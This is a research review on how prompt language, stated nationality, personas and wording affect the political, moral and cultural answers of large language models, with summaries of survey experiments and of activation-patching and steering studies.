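Post-training in one language can affect the others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two models to prefer left-wing or right-wing views, using only English text from party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. This makes Labat and colleagues' suggestion plausible.

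The same study casts doubt on the idea that post-training has made answers to environmental questions consistent across languages. Before the extra training, answers differed most clearly between languages on environmental protection, with more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Both results may hold, because a model can firmly endorse protecting the environment in general and still vary on particular policies. But the uniform answers could also have come from pretraining, if texts in the eight European languages agree more about gender equality than about family duties. Testing this would require comparing models before and after post-training. Labat and colleagues tested several such pairs, but the versions without post-training were too erratic to be useful.

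### One wording in each language

Labat and colleagues used only one wording of each question per language, and they acknowledge that they did not test paraphrases. If a model agrees more often in German than in English, the cause may be the German language or that particular German sentence. The 5,760 prompts don't distinguish between these explanations, because the 720 German ones all contain the same sentence.

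A translation can preserve a question's topic but change something else that affects the answer. Two of the four statements whose answers differ most by language use the word "duty". If the usual translation suggests a legal obligation in one language and a moral one in another, both people and models might agree less often in the first language. The translated answer options recur in many questions, so if "agree" sounds weaker in one language, it could shift the answers to all of them.

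The content also varied in five of the 24 questions. The English version refers to British people or Great Britain, and the versions for other countries refer to their own people or country. These questions were not among the most sensitive to language, so they don't explain the main result, but they give the model a clue about its audience.

Researchers often check translations with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that translations of the same moral scenario had similar embeddings and concludes that translation was probably not the main cause of differing judgments. Similar embeddings are good evidence against gross mistranslation, but they don't show that a model would answer two wordings the same way, because even reordering the options, which leaves the meaning intact, changes answers.

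*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) offers a better argument against poor translation as the cause. It used two sets of translated moral questions, and the language effect was larger in the set whose translations were closer in meaning to the originals (average similarity of 0.79, against 0.71 for the other set). If poor translation caused the effect, the reverse would be expected. But the two sets also contained different questions, which could explain the difference.

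The more direct approach is to reword the questions within each language and compare the resulting changes in answers with those between languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) varied only the instructions, using 11 versions in 14 languages, and left the political statements unchanged. But paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, so some of the differences in answers between them reflect a real change in the question.

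### Rewording the questions

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested new translations and paraphrases. They used the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) answered it four times each in English, Spanish and French.

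The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English original. In Spanish, this changed the wording of 55 of the 62 statements. Averaging the size of the shifts across the five models shows how far a new language and a new translation each moved the scores:

| Axis and language | From English to the official translation | From the official to the machine translation |
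|---|---|---|
| Economic, Spanish | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Social, Spanish | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Economic, French | 1.81 | 0.63 |
| Social, French | 2.02 | 0.37 |

Changing the language had a larger effect than changing the translation in every row, and the effect was about five times as large on the social axis. Much of this difference comes from GPT-3.5. Without it, language still has the larger effect in three of the four rows, but on the economic axis in Spanish the two effects are about equal, at 0.47 for language and 0.51 for translation. This comparison is the best evidence that language matters beyond the choice of translation. However, two translations of the same English sentence may share its peculiarities, so they probably differ less than two independent wordings would.

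Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased each version by machine-translating it into German and back. In English, the paraphrasing moved four of the five models to the right on the economic axis by 0.9 to 2.5 points, more than the average effect of switching to Spanish. The English and paraphrased answers came from separate sessions, and translation through German may have altered some meanings, so wording may not explain the whole shift.

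Changing the English wording also changed the apparent language effect. GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the gap was almost exactly zero with the paraphrases. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 had shown almost no economic gap between the two languages, but with the paraphrases they were 1.0 to 1.9 points further left in Spanish, probably because their English answers had moved to the right. A researcher who tested only one English wording could have attributed this gap to Spanish.

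Some effects of language persisted. GPT-3.5 was still much further right and more authoritarian in French than in English, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large were still more libertarian in French. These shifts are too large and consistent to come from incidental differences in wording, but they go in opposite directions. The simplest corpus explanation doesn't easily account for this, because models that learned from broadly similar French text should shift in broadly similar ways. The models may have diverged because of differences in post-training or in what each associates with French speakers.

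Weeber and colleagues also accounted for wording before comparing languages. They gave 15 models 239 political statements in five languages, kept only the six models that passed at least half of a set of tests for consistency across wordings, and averaged the answers over the wordings. The models' overall left-right position in English did not differ significantly from their position in any other language, and differences on single issues were rare. One would expect this result if most language effects are really wording effects. But all five languages are Western European and the statements concern European politics, so there may have been few cultural differences to find.

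### Many statements instead of many wordings

Researchers can also limit the influence of wording by asking about many different statements, so that unrelated translation quirks largely cancel out. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 considered the arguments for and against each statement in English and Chinese before agreeing or disagreeing. Negru and colleagues used the answers to score the models on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

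They compared the two languages with a *bootstrap* test, which draws many new sets of statements at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the languages for each set. If almost all the differences fall on the same side of zero, the result doesn't depend on a few statements, and researchers call it significant.

Most differences between the English and Chinese scores were not significant. GPT's scores differed significantly on two of the six dimensions, avoidance of uncertainty and long-term orientation. DeepSeek's differed significantly on acceptance of unequal power and long-term orientation. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT's long-term score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese, while DeepSeek's fell only from 1.09 to 1.00. It is puzzling that DeepSeek's drop was significant, since one changed answer among the 24 relevant statements could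 produce it.

The results are evidence against a broad shift in cultural values whenever someone writes in Chinese. They don't rule out moderate shifts, because each dimension had only 24 to 116 statements. GPT's indulgence score, for example, changed by 0.32, which was not statistically significant. Negru and colleagues also used Google Translate without having a Chinese speaker check the translations, and random translation errors would make a consistent effect harder to detect.

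Using more statements reduces the influence of quirks in individual statements, but not of anything that affects every statement in a language. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), for instance, a bootstrap over 62 political statements gave a range of −3.35 to −1.59 for the average position in Portuguese and −0.97 to 0.86 in Spanish. The ranges don't overlap, so a few odd statements can't explain the gap between these closely related languages. But the gap could still come from a difference in how the two versions translate "agree", or from a general tendency to say yes more often in one language, if agreeing with the statements tends to count towards one side. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) addresses this problem in six languages by varying the form of the question and whether its wording is positive or negative. A model that holds a view should reverse its answer when the statement is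 reversed, while one that merely tends to agree will accept both versions.

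## Does the effect of language survive when the user's country is stated?

Some differences between answers in different languages are too large and consistent to be chance effects of wording, but they could still arise because the model infers the user's country from the language. If that is the only cause, stating the country should remove the effect of language, and Hindi and English prompts that both say "I am from India" should get the same answer.

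Testing this requires a crossed design, which varies the prompt language and the stated country independently. Two languages (English and Hindi) and three versions of the country (India, Canada or none) give six kinds of prompt. These are the useful comparisons between them:

| Prompts to compare | What the difference measures | If language is only a clue to nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English, no country stated | Total language effect | Can be large |
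| English with and without "I am from India" | Effect of the country when the language gives little hint of it | Can be large |
| Hindi with and without "I am from India" | What the country adds to the language | Small |
| Hindi and English, both with "I am from India" | Language effect with the country fixed | None |
| Hindi and English, both with "I am from Canada" | Language effect when language and country conflict | None |

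The direct test is to compare the Hindi and English answers when both prompts say "I am from India". The Canadian prompts are a harder test because the language and the stated country suggest different audiences. Comparing the Hindi prompt that says "I am from India" with the Hindi prompt that states no country checks the reasoning behind the test. If adding that sentence changes the answer a lot, the model can't have been treating Hindi as a strong sign of an Indian user.

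### Three ways to mention a country

A prompt can introduce a country in three ways, and researchers have often used one without asking whether the others would give the same result.

- A *user description*, such as "I am from India", tells the model who is asking. The model remains an assistant.
- An *assigned persona*, such as "Answer as if you are from India", tells the model whom to play. It says nothing about who is asking.
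- A *forecast*, such as "How do you think someone from India would answer?", asks for a prediction. The model speaks neither as an Indian nor to one.

Describing the user tests the accommodation version of the audience explanation, giving the model a persona tests the speaker version, and asking it for a forecast tests its picture of a country's people. If its forecasts for India differ between Hindi and English, its picture of Indians depends on the language, but the model's own values may not.

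Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared the three directly in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt or Spanish with Mexico. They measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1.

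| Prompt, in the country's language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| User description | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| Assigned persona | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Forecast | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.255 |

In all four models, a persona changes answers more than a user description does, and a forecast changes them more than a persona does. So a study that assigns personas can't measure how much a model adapts to its users. These results may understate the gap between forecasts and the other prompts, because every prompt, including the forecasts, ended by telling the model, if unsure, to pick the option that "best matches your view".

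The table doesn't show whether language still matters once the country is known. Every country prompt was in the country's own language, so there was no English prompt from an Egyptian to compare with the Arabic one. The first row also understates the effect of language, because three of the 13 combinations were for English-speaking countries, where the question-only prompt is the same as the baseline.

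### Ten dilemmas, with and without a country

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) included the missing English prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave aging parents for a job abroad. The users came from ten countries. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings.

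The study used four conditions. The English prompts without a country served as a baseline and counted as American, and the other three conditions covered the remaining nine countries. These are the average ratings across models and countries:

| Prompt language | No country stated | "I am from [country]" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| The country's own language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

On average, the results are close to what screening off predicts. Switching from English to the country's own language lowers the rating by 0.29 when no country is stated, but changes it by only 0.03 when the country is stated. Stating the country lowers the rating by 0.52 in English but by only 0.20 in the country's language, as one would expect if the language had already supplied part of the information.

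However, the average of 0.03 combines shifts in opposite directions. With the country fixed, using the country's language made Claude's advice 0.144 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.094 points more individualist, but this shift was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, while Claude and Gemini also respond to the language.

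The evidence is too limited to support such a precise conclusion. Each model gave one reply per prompt, making 90 pairs of replies per model. Ten of those pairs involve no change of language because all of Nigeria's prompts were in English. Claude's shift of 0.144 would result if one of the two judges changed its rating by a single point in 26 of the 90 pairs. The judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation.

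Random disagreement between judges mostly hides real effects and seldom creates false ones, but a bias linked to language could create one. Jeripity Venkata doesn't mention translating the replies, so the judges apparently rated the Hindi and English advice in the original languages, and formal Hindi might strike them as more deferential. The prompts came from Google Translate, with one wording per language.

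The statistical tests are also borderline. A common correction for running three tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to 0.0167. Claude's p-value was 0.017 and Gemini's was 0.034, so neither clearly passes. GPT-5.4's was 0.097, above even the uncorrected threshold, but its shift was in the same direction as Gemini's and two thirds as large. The difference in their p-values is therefore not a good reason to treat Gemini and GPT-5.4 as different kinds of system.

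The stated country had a larger effect than the language alone in all three models. Measured in standard deviations from the English baseline, the effects were −1.21 and −0.75 respectively for Gemini, −0.61 and −0.32 for GPT-5.4, and −0.55 and −0.39 for Claude. But each model's two figures depend on the same ten baseline replies. The 95% interval for Claude's country effect runs from −1.35 to 0.13, so even that effect could be zero.

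The baseline has another problem, because the judges' instructions named the user's country. The judges were told the user was American when they rated the baseline replies, and Indian, Korean and so on when they rated the others. Nigeria provides a rough check, because its prompts without a stated country had the same English text as the baseline, but the judges were told the user was Nigerian. The average rating was 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline, so changing the country named to the judges made little difference, at least in this case.

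If the audience explanation is right, stating the user's country should make the most difference for languages such as Arabic, English and Spanish, which, as *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, belong to many countries with different values. Stating the country lowered ratings by 0.53 for Mexicans writing in Spanish and by 0.40 for Nigerians writing in English, but by only 0.22 for Indians writing in Hindi and 0.11 for Koreans. The Chinese result doesn't fit, because the rating fell by 0.45 even though most people who write in simplified Chinese live in China. Each figure compares two sets of just 30 replies.

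### Answering in Korean or as a Korean speaker

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used far more questions. They took 600 requests for advice about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum on interpersonal problems. They translated the requests into 12 languages and gave them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

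The main comparison was between two ways of getting, say, Korean advice. In the first, the model read the question in Korean, answered in Korean and then translated its answer into English. In the second, it read the original English question after the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker", and answered in English. If a Korean prompt works by making the model answer as a typical Korean speaker would, the two methods should produce similar advice.

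Won and Hu added two strategies to find out where any difference arises. One translated the question into Korean and back into English before the model answered it, which shows how much of the effect comes from meaning lost in translation. The other gave the model the question in Korean but told it to answer in English, which separates the effect of reading in Korean from that of writing in it.

In one task, the models chose between confrontation (raising the problem directly), redirection (for example, finding a mediator or a compromise) and disengagement. The following shares are averages over the 12 languages and eight models:

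| What the model received | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English question after translation there and back | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Question in the other language, answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| English question with a native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

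Translating the question into the other language and back didn't reduce confrontation, so lost meaning is an unlikely cause of the drop, although translating back could also undo an odd choice of words in the Korean version. Confrontation was 6.6 percentage points lower when both the question and answer were in the other language than with the back-translated question. Changing only the question's language, with the answer still in English, accounted for 5.3 of those points. The language of the question therefore affects what the models recommend, and the language of the answer adds little.

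Tone followed a different pattern. GPT-4o rated the models' open-ended advice for attention to other people's feelings and relationships. Compared with advice on the original English questions, the ratings were 0.12 standard deviations lower when the models only read the other language and 0.38 lower when they also wrote in it. So tone seems to depend mostly on the language the models write in. But the models had translated those replies into English before GPT-4o rated them, which may have removed some of the warmth.

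The native-speaker persona reduced confrontation by less than the language did, but it lowered attention to feelings by more (0.59 standard deviations). It still reproduced some differences between languages. Confrontation was less common for Japanese, Korean and Chinese (23.0% in the language and 28.0% with the persona) than for German, Dutch and Swedish (34.1% and 37.0%).

The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 38.4% of the time on the back-translated questions, 19.3% in the other language and 30.4% with the persona. For Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the figures were 48.9%, 46.3% and 45.4%. Claude was considerably more confrontational with the persona than in the other language, while Gemma was slightly less so.

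Won and Hu checked whether the average result depended on the persona's wording or on the translations. Two other wordings, tested with 100 questions and two models, also produced more confrontation than working in the language did. When they kept only the questions whose translations were closest to the original, the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12 languages.

The results show that a native-speaker persona is a poor substitute for prompting in the language. They don't rule out the audience explanation, because the two prompts imply different audiences. A Korean question suggests a Korean user, whereas a native Korean speaker answering an English question is presumably advising an English speaker. A model that adapts to its users should treat the two cases differently. To separate the persona from the language, Won and Hu would also have needed Korean prompts with a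 Korean persona and English prompts from a Korean user.

### Chinese and American personas in both languages

Two studies from December 2025 combined each language with each nationality, including mismatched pairs, but both assigned the model a persona instead of describing a user.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested ten American and ten Chinese models on two questionnaires, one with 36 statements about moral principles and one with 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The models answered in English or Chinese, as a Chinese person, as an American or with no assigned nationality, 20 times in each condition. The researchers compared each model's pattern of answers with those of individual Chinese and American participants using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

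On the World Values Survey questions, models were 0.042 more similar to participants when the prompt was in the participants' language and 0.038 more similar when the persona had their nationality. On the moral questionnaire, the figures were 0.017 and 0.014. The analysis apparently covers only the runs in which the model was given a nationality, so the language effects are measured with the persona held fixed. They would be close to zero if stating a nationality removed the effect of language, but they are at least as large as the persona effects.

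Both effects are small, however. Without a persona, the models' World Values Survey answers were 0.30 more similar to Americans' answers than to Chinese participants' answers. The p-values reported for the language effects are tiny, partly because the analysis compares every model with thousands of people. It includes 20 models, so the evidence that the effects hold for other models is much weaker than the p-values suggest.

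In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) had six models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models answered as "an average person", either with no nationality or with "from China" or "from the United States" added. Each model answered 20 times per condition.

Luther and Brown published the scores for every combination, so the gap between each model's Chinese and English answers can be calculated for each persona. Each figure below is the sum of the differences on the six dimensions, each normally scored from 0 to 100.

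| Model | No nationality | Chinese persona | American persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 174 | 86 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 204 | 67 | 151 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 83 | 174 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 213 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 180 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 120 | 89 | 104 |
| Average | 131 | 120 | 114 |

Stating the user's nationality reduced the average gap between languages by only about a tenth. A Chinese persona narrowed the gap between the Chinese and English answers by 26% to 67% in four of the six models, but widened it in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

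Giving GPT-5 a Chinese persona widened the gap between its individualism scores in English and Chinese. Without a nationality, the model scored 85 in English and 82 in Chinese. With the persona, it scored 48 in Chinese and −6 in English, which is off the normal scale. The English instruction seems to have evoked an extreme stereotype of a collectivist Chinese person, while the Chinese instruction evoked a milder one. DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly. Its Chinese persona scored 97 in Chinese and 10 in English.

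Personas were generally more effective in English. Luther and Brown report that personas moved answers 18.7% closer to the target countries' scores in English, but only 4.9% closer in Chinese. The language effect that remains under a persona may therefore reflect how well instructions work in each language more than the values a model expresses without an assigned nationality.

Part of every figure in the table is noise. Luther and Brown set the temperature to 2, which makes answers highly variable, and summing absolute differences counts random variation as a gap. Hofstede's formulas also multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so a change of half a point on one question can move a score by 20. Some of the questions asked how "the average person" feels, so the task was partly to predict other people's feelings.

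### The language of the persona and the language of the question

A prompt with a persona contains a description of the person and a question. Most studies translate both together. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, translated them separately when they tested JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI. JEV receives a question with fixed answer options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text.

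Asseri and Asseri gave JEV the same Hofstede survey with 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, which they matched for age and gender. They measured how much of the difference between the two countries' published scores the model reproduced when the persona changed from American to Saudi. In the request format that TypeSafe recommends, the figure was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic. They separated the two languages in a second format, which resembles a chatbot prompt:

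| Language of the question | Persona description in English | Persona description in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

An Arabic question lowered the figure by an average of 29.5 percentage points. An Arabic persona description lowered it by only 3.9 points, which is compatible with no effect. If Arabic mattered as a clue to the respondent's identity, an Arabic description should have worked as a clue too, and neither should have mattered much when the prompt already identified the respondent as Saudi.

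The most likely cause is the wording of particular questions. JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American personas that employees should never break an organization's rules, but the gap shrank from 0.54 points on a five-point scale in English to 0.06 in Arabic. The gap on whether to avoid having two bosses fell from 0.30 in English to zero in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the change comes from Arabic itself or from that translation.

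The effect of Arabic also depended on how the request used the persona. When the researchers asked for a forecast of the described respondent's answer, the figures were 89% in English and 42% in Arabic, the widest gap among the eight formats they tried. This is another sign that forecasts and personas are not interchangeable, though a model that writes no text and learned mainly from English may not behave like a chatbot.

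Without any persona, switching to Arabic did not reliably move JEV's answers toward Saudi ones. In the recommended format, the answers moved in the expected direction on only one of six dimensions. In the other formats, they did so on three or four, about as many as chance would produce. This is evidence against the idea that a prompt's language leads a model to answer like someone from a particular country, though Arabic does little to indicate Saudi Arabia rather than Egypt or Morocco.

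Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) ran a much broader study in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asking ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The 2025 preprint reports 332,640 responses in total and notes that native speakers corrected the translations. The instruction brought answers closer to those of the country's people than using the country's language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

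This fits the idea that stating the culture makes the language redundant, but doesn't establish it, because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's conclusion is about how close the answers came to real people's. Two sets of answers can be equally close to those and still differ from each other, just as Claude's and Gemini's opposite shifts almost canceled out in the average from Jeripity Venkata's study. The instruction also asked for a cultural perspective, so it resembles a persona more than a description of the user.

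### What a remaining language effect proves

If language still changes the answer after the user has stated a country, the model is not using language only as a clue to nationality, so the simplest audience explanation is wrong. A fuller version could still be right, because Indians who write in Hindi, for example, may differ from Indians who write in English in more than language.

Miao and colleagues treated the sentence "I am from [country]" as the most a prompt could reveal about a user's culture. That is reasonable for units of measurement, since nearly everyone in France uses Celsius, but we can infer much less about someone's views on marriage from knowing that they are Indian.

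Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favors staying near one's parents with a probability of 0.8 when it advises Indians from traditional families and 0.5 when it advises other Indians. Suppose it also assigns a probability of 0.7 that an Indian who writes in Hindi comes from a traditional family, compared with 0.4 for one who writes in English. The probability that it favors staying will then be (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09 higher for those who write in Hindi, even though every user has said "I am from India".

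A small remaining effect is therefore weak evidence against the audience explanation. A remaining effect nearly as large as the original one is stronger evidence, because the model would have to infer huge differences between people of the same nationality who write in different languages. The direction of the effect also matters, because Indians who write in English are more likely to live in cities and to have been to university, so a model that adapts to its audience should give them more individualist advice. If the shifts in Jeripity Venkata's study are real, Claude's fits this prediction and Gemini's doesn't.

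The model may also discount what the user says, as models sometimes did in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues. If a user writes "I am from Canada" in Hindi, the model might still infer that the user has Indian parents, and that inference could be correct.

Personas add a further difficulty because they prompt the model to play a typical member of a nation. GPT-5's Chinese persona in English is an extreme example. A difference between answers in Chinese and answers as a Chinese person may therefore reflect an exaggerated persona and reveal little about the effect of language. User descriptions can also produce stereotyped answers. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than Japanese survey answers would suggest.

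Evidence against the audience explanation also doesn't automatically support the corpus explanation. Most of these studies used a single translation of each question, so a language effect that remains when the country is fixed could still be an effect of wording, as the Arabic items suggest. This risk is smaller in Won and Hu's study because it used 600 unrelated questions. However, the short instruction in each language was the same for every question and could have influenced all the answers. Won and Hu also never told the models where the user came from. Jeripity Venkata did, but used only ten dilemmas.

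## Do language and stated country act on the model in the same place?

A Turkish prompt and the sentence "I live in Turkey" can lead a model to the same answer through different internal processes. If language matters only as a clue to the user's country, both cues should change the model's internal representation of that country, which should then determine the answer. If Turkish instead leads the model to say what Turkish writers usually say, it could change the answer without involving that representation. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers have turned to open models, whose internal states they can read and alter.

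### Copying and adding activations

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. The activation at the last token matters most here because the model computes the next token from it.

*Activation patching* reveals which layers carry a piece of information. The researcher:

1. runs the model on a source prompt, such as a question in Russian, and saves the last token's activation after one layer
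2. runs the model on a target prompt, such as the same question in English, and replaces its activation at that layer with the saved one
3. lets the remaining layers finish and checks whether the answer has changed
4. repeats this for every layer

If the English question now gets the answer the model gave in Russian, the copied activation contained whatever made the model favor that answer.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push answers one way. To build one for Turkey, they collect activations for questions that begin with "I live in Turkey" (the set D⁺) and for the same questions without that sentence (D⁻). They then subtract one average from the other:

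v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, and each sum covers the prompts in its own set. Whatever the questions have in common cancels out, which leaves the average effect of the sentence. When the model later answers a new question, the researchers add the vector to its activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. If this works, the model answers as if the prompt contained "I live in Turkey".

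### Names, cities and drinks

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used both methods to compare the two cues. They first measured how much each cue changes the answers of seven models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Gemma and Llama. The questions were in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and most offered a local and an American option. For example, the models picked the user's likely name (Sergey or Bill) or city, or the most common alcoholic drink "around here" (rakı or whiskey).

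Asking in English and naming the country produced more local answers than asking in the local language without naming it, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 68 points, in Bengali, for Aya-8B, a model designed to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps: 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Putting a single culturally specific word, such as "baklava" or "lira", before the question greatly reduced the gap in every model and language.

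Two details somewhat inflate these results. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when the prompt gave no country. One of the four words for each country was also a city, such as Istanbul, which could reveal where the user lives.

The weak effect of language is a problem for both the corpus and the audience explanation. About 60% of the questions were about names or cities, so they directly asked the model to guess something about the user. Miao and colleagues found that Qwen could easily infer a user's country from the language, but the models here often didn't use that clue. Turkish text presumably mentions rakı more often than whiskey, yet asking in Turkish often didn't produce the local answer. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". It answered "green", the usual color in Japan, only when the question mentioned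 Japan.

### The same layers, but perhaps not the same information

Veselovsky and colleagues patched activations in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. To study language, they copied activations from questions in the local language into the English versions. To study the stated country, they copied them from questions with "I live in [country]" into the same questions without it.

The options had letters as labels in the source prompt and numbers in the target prompt, so the model's answer showed what the patch had transferred. If the model answered "B", the patch had transferred the source's finished answer. If it answered "2", the patch had transferred a preference for the local option, which the model expressed using the target's own label.

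Patches in early layers had little effect because later layers overwrote them with information from the target prompt. Patches from about layer 23 to layer 30 made the model choose the local option, using that option's letter in the target prompt. Patches in the last layers made the model copy the letter from the source prompt. Language and stated country both influenced the choice of the local option in the same layers, but the effect of language was weaker.

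We would expect this if both cues change a single representation of the country, but these may also be the layers where the model matches any information in the prompt to the options. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison. They gave three models 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, such as what an Indonesian host should do with a wrapped gift. Some prompts also stated the real norm (to open it later) or a false one (to open it immediately).

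The false norm affected answers mainly through a narrow band of layers. Blocking the model's access to it only in layers 12–15 of Llama's 32 had 73% of the effect of blocking it in every layer, and blocking it only in layers 18–23 of Gemma's 48 had 86%. True norms took effect in the same layers. Since two statements with opposite meanings can take effect in the same layers, the patching results don't show that Turkish and "I live in Turkey" give the model the same information.

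### One direction across languages

Steering provides better evidence, because a steering vector has a direction as well as a location. Veselovsky and colleagues built vectors from English prompts with and without a stated country, and these vectors also made answers in the other languages more local. Subtracting them made the answers more American. Vectors built only from questions about names also worked on the other topics. The model therefore seems to have a direction for something like "this context is Turkish" that doesn't depend on the prompt language or the exact topic.

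They also built vectors from prompts in the local language, and a "universal" vector for each language by averaging the vectors for the other countries. These are the shares of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Prompt language | Language alone | With universal vector | With the country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| French | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
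| Russian | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkish | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |

Language alone did only slightly better than random guessing, which would give 50% with two options. On average, a country's own vector had a little under half the effect of stating the country. That figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from the layer and strength that worked best.

The universal vector is more revealing because the one for Russian contained nothing from the Russian prompts. If it produces Russian answers, the model must be getting the country from the language of the question. That would mean the model had already linked the prompt to Russia but wasn't using that link in its answers.

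However, the vector might only steer the model away from the American answer. To check this, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model five options, one from each culture. The universal vector raised local answers from 28.6% to 56.5% in Russian, from 28.5% to 44.1% in Turkish, from 41.8% to 53.7% in Bengali and from 23.3% to 29.2% in French. Suppose, as the worst case, that all the wrong answers had been American and the vector spread them evenly over the other four options. Local answers would then rise to 46% in Russian and Turkish, 56% in Bengali and 42% in French. Only the Russian result is higher than this, so the check doesn't rule out that the vector only steers away from the American answer in the other three languages.

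Vectors built by subtracting the activation for an English question from the activation for its translation worked less well. In the four languages other than English, they raised the share of local answers by about 7 points on average, compared with 16 for vectors based on a stated country. One possible reason is that Turkish text, for example, lacks strong cultural tendencies of its own, since the difference between Turkish and English activations might be expected to contain them. But that difference also includes grammar and script, which could obscure a cultural direction, and the test prompts were already in Turkish, so the vector may have had little left to add.

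The shared direction fits the audience explanation best, since one learned from a sentence about the user in one language has a similar effect in another. But this doesn't prove that the model represents the user. The word "baklava" also made answers more Turkish, even though it doesn't establish who is asking. The model may instead represent the setting of the conversation.

### Neurons for language and for culture

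In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They found language neurons by running four models on Wikipedia in six languages and selecting the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages. They found culture neurons the same way, using proverbs, survey statements, stories and other cultural text. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not among the language neurons.

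Switching off a culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on their predictions for other cultures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about 76.3% of the decline.

This suggests that a model can represent a culture partly independently of its language, which it must do for an English sentence to evoke that culture. But at least some of the cultural text was in the culture's own language, such as a German sentence stating that family is important. A neuron that responds to informal German but narrowly misses the cutoff on Wikipedia would count as a neuron for German culture. Testing the neurons on English text about Germany would be more convincing.

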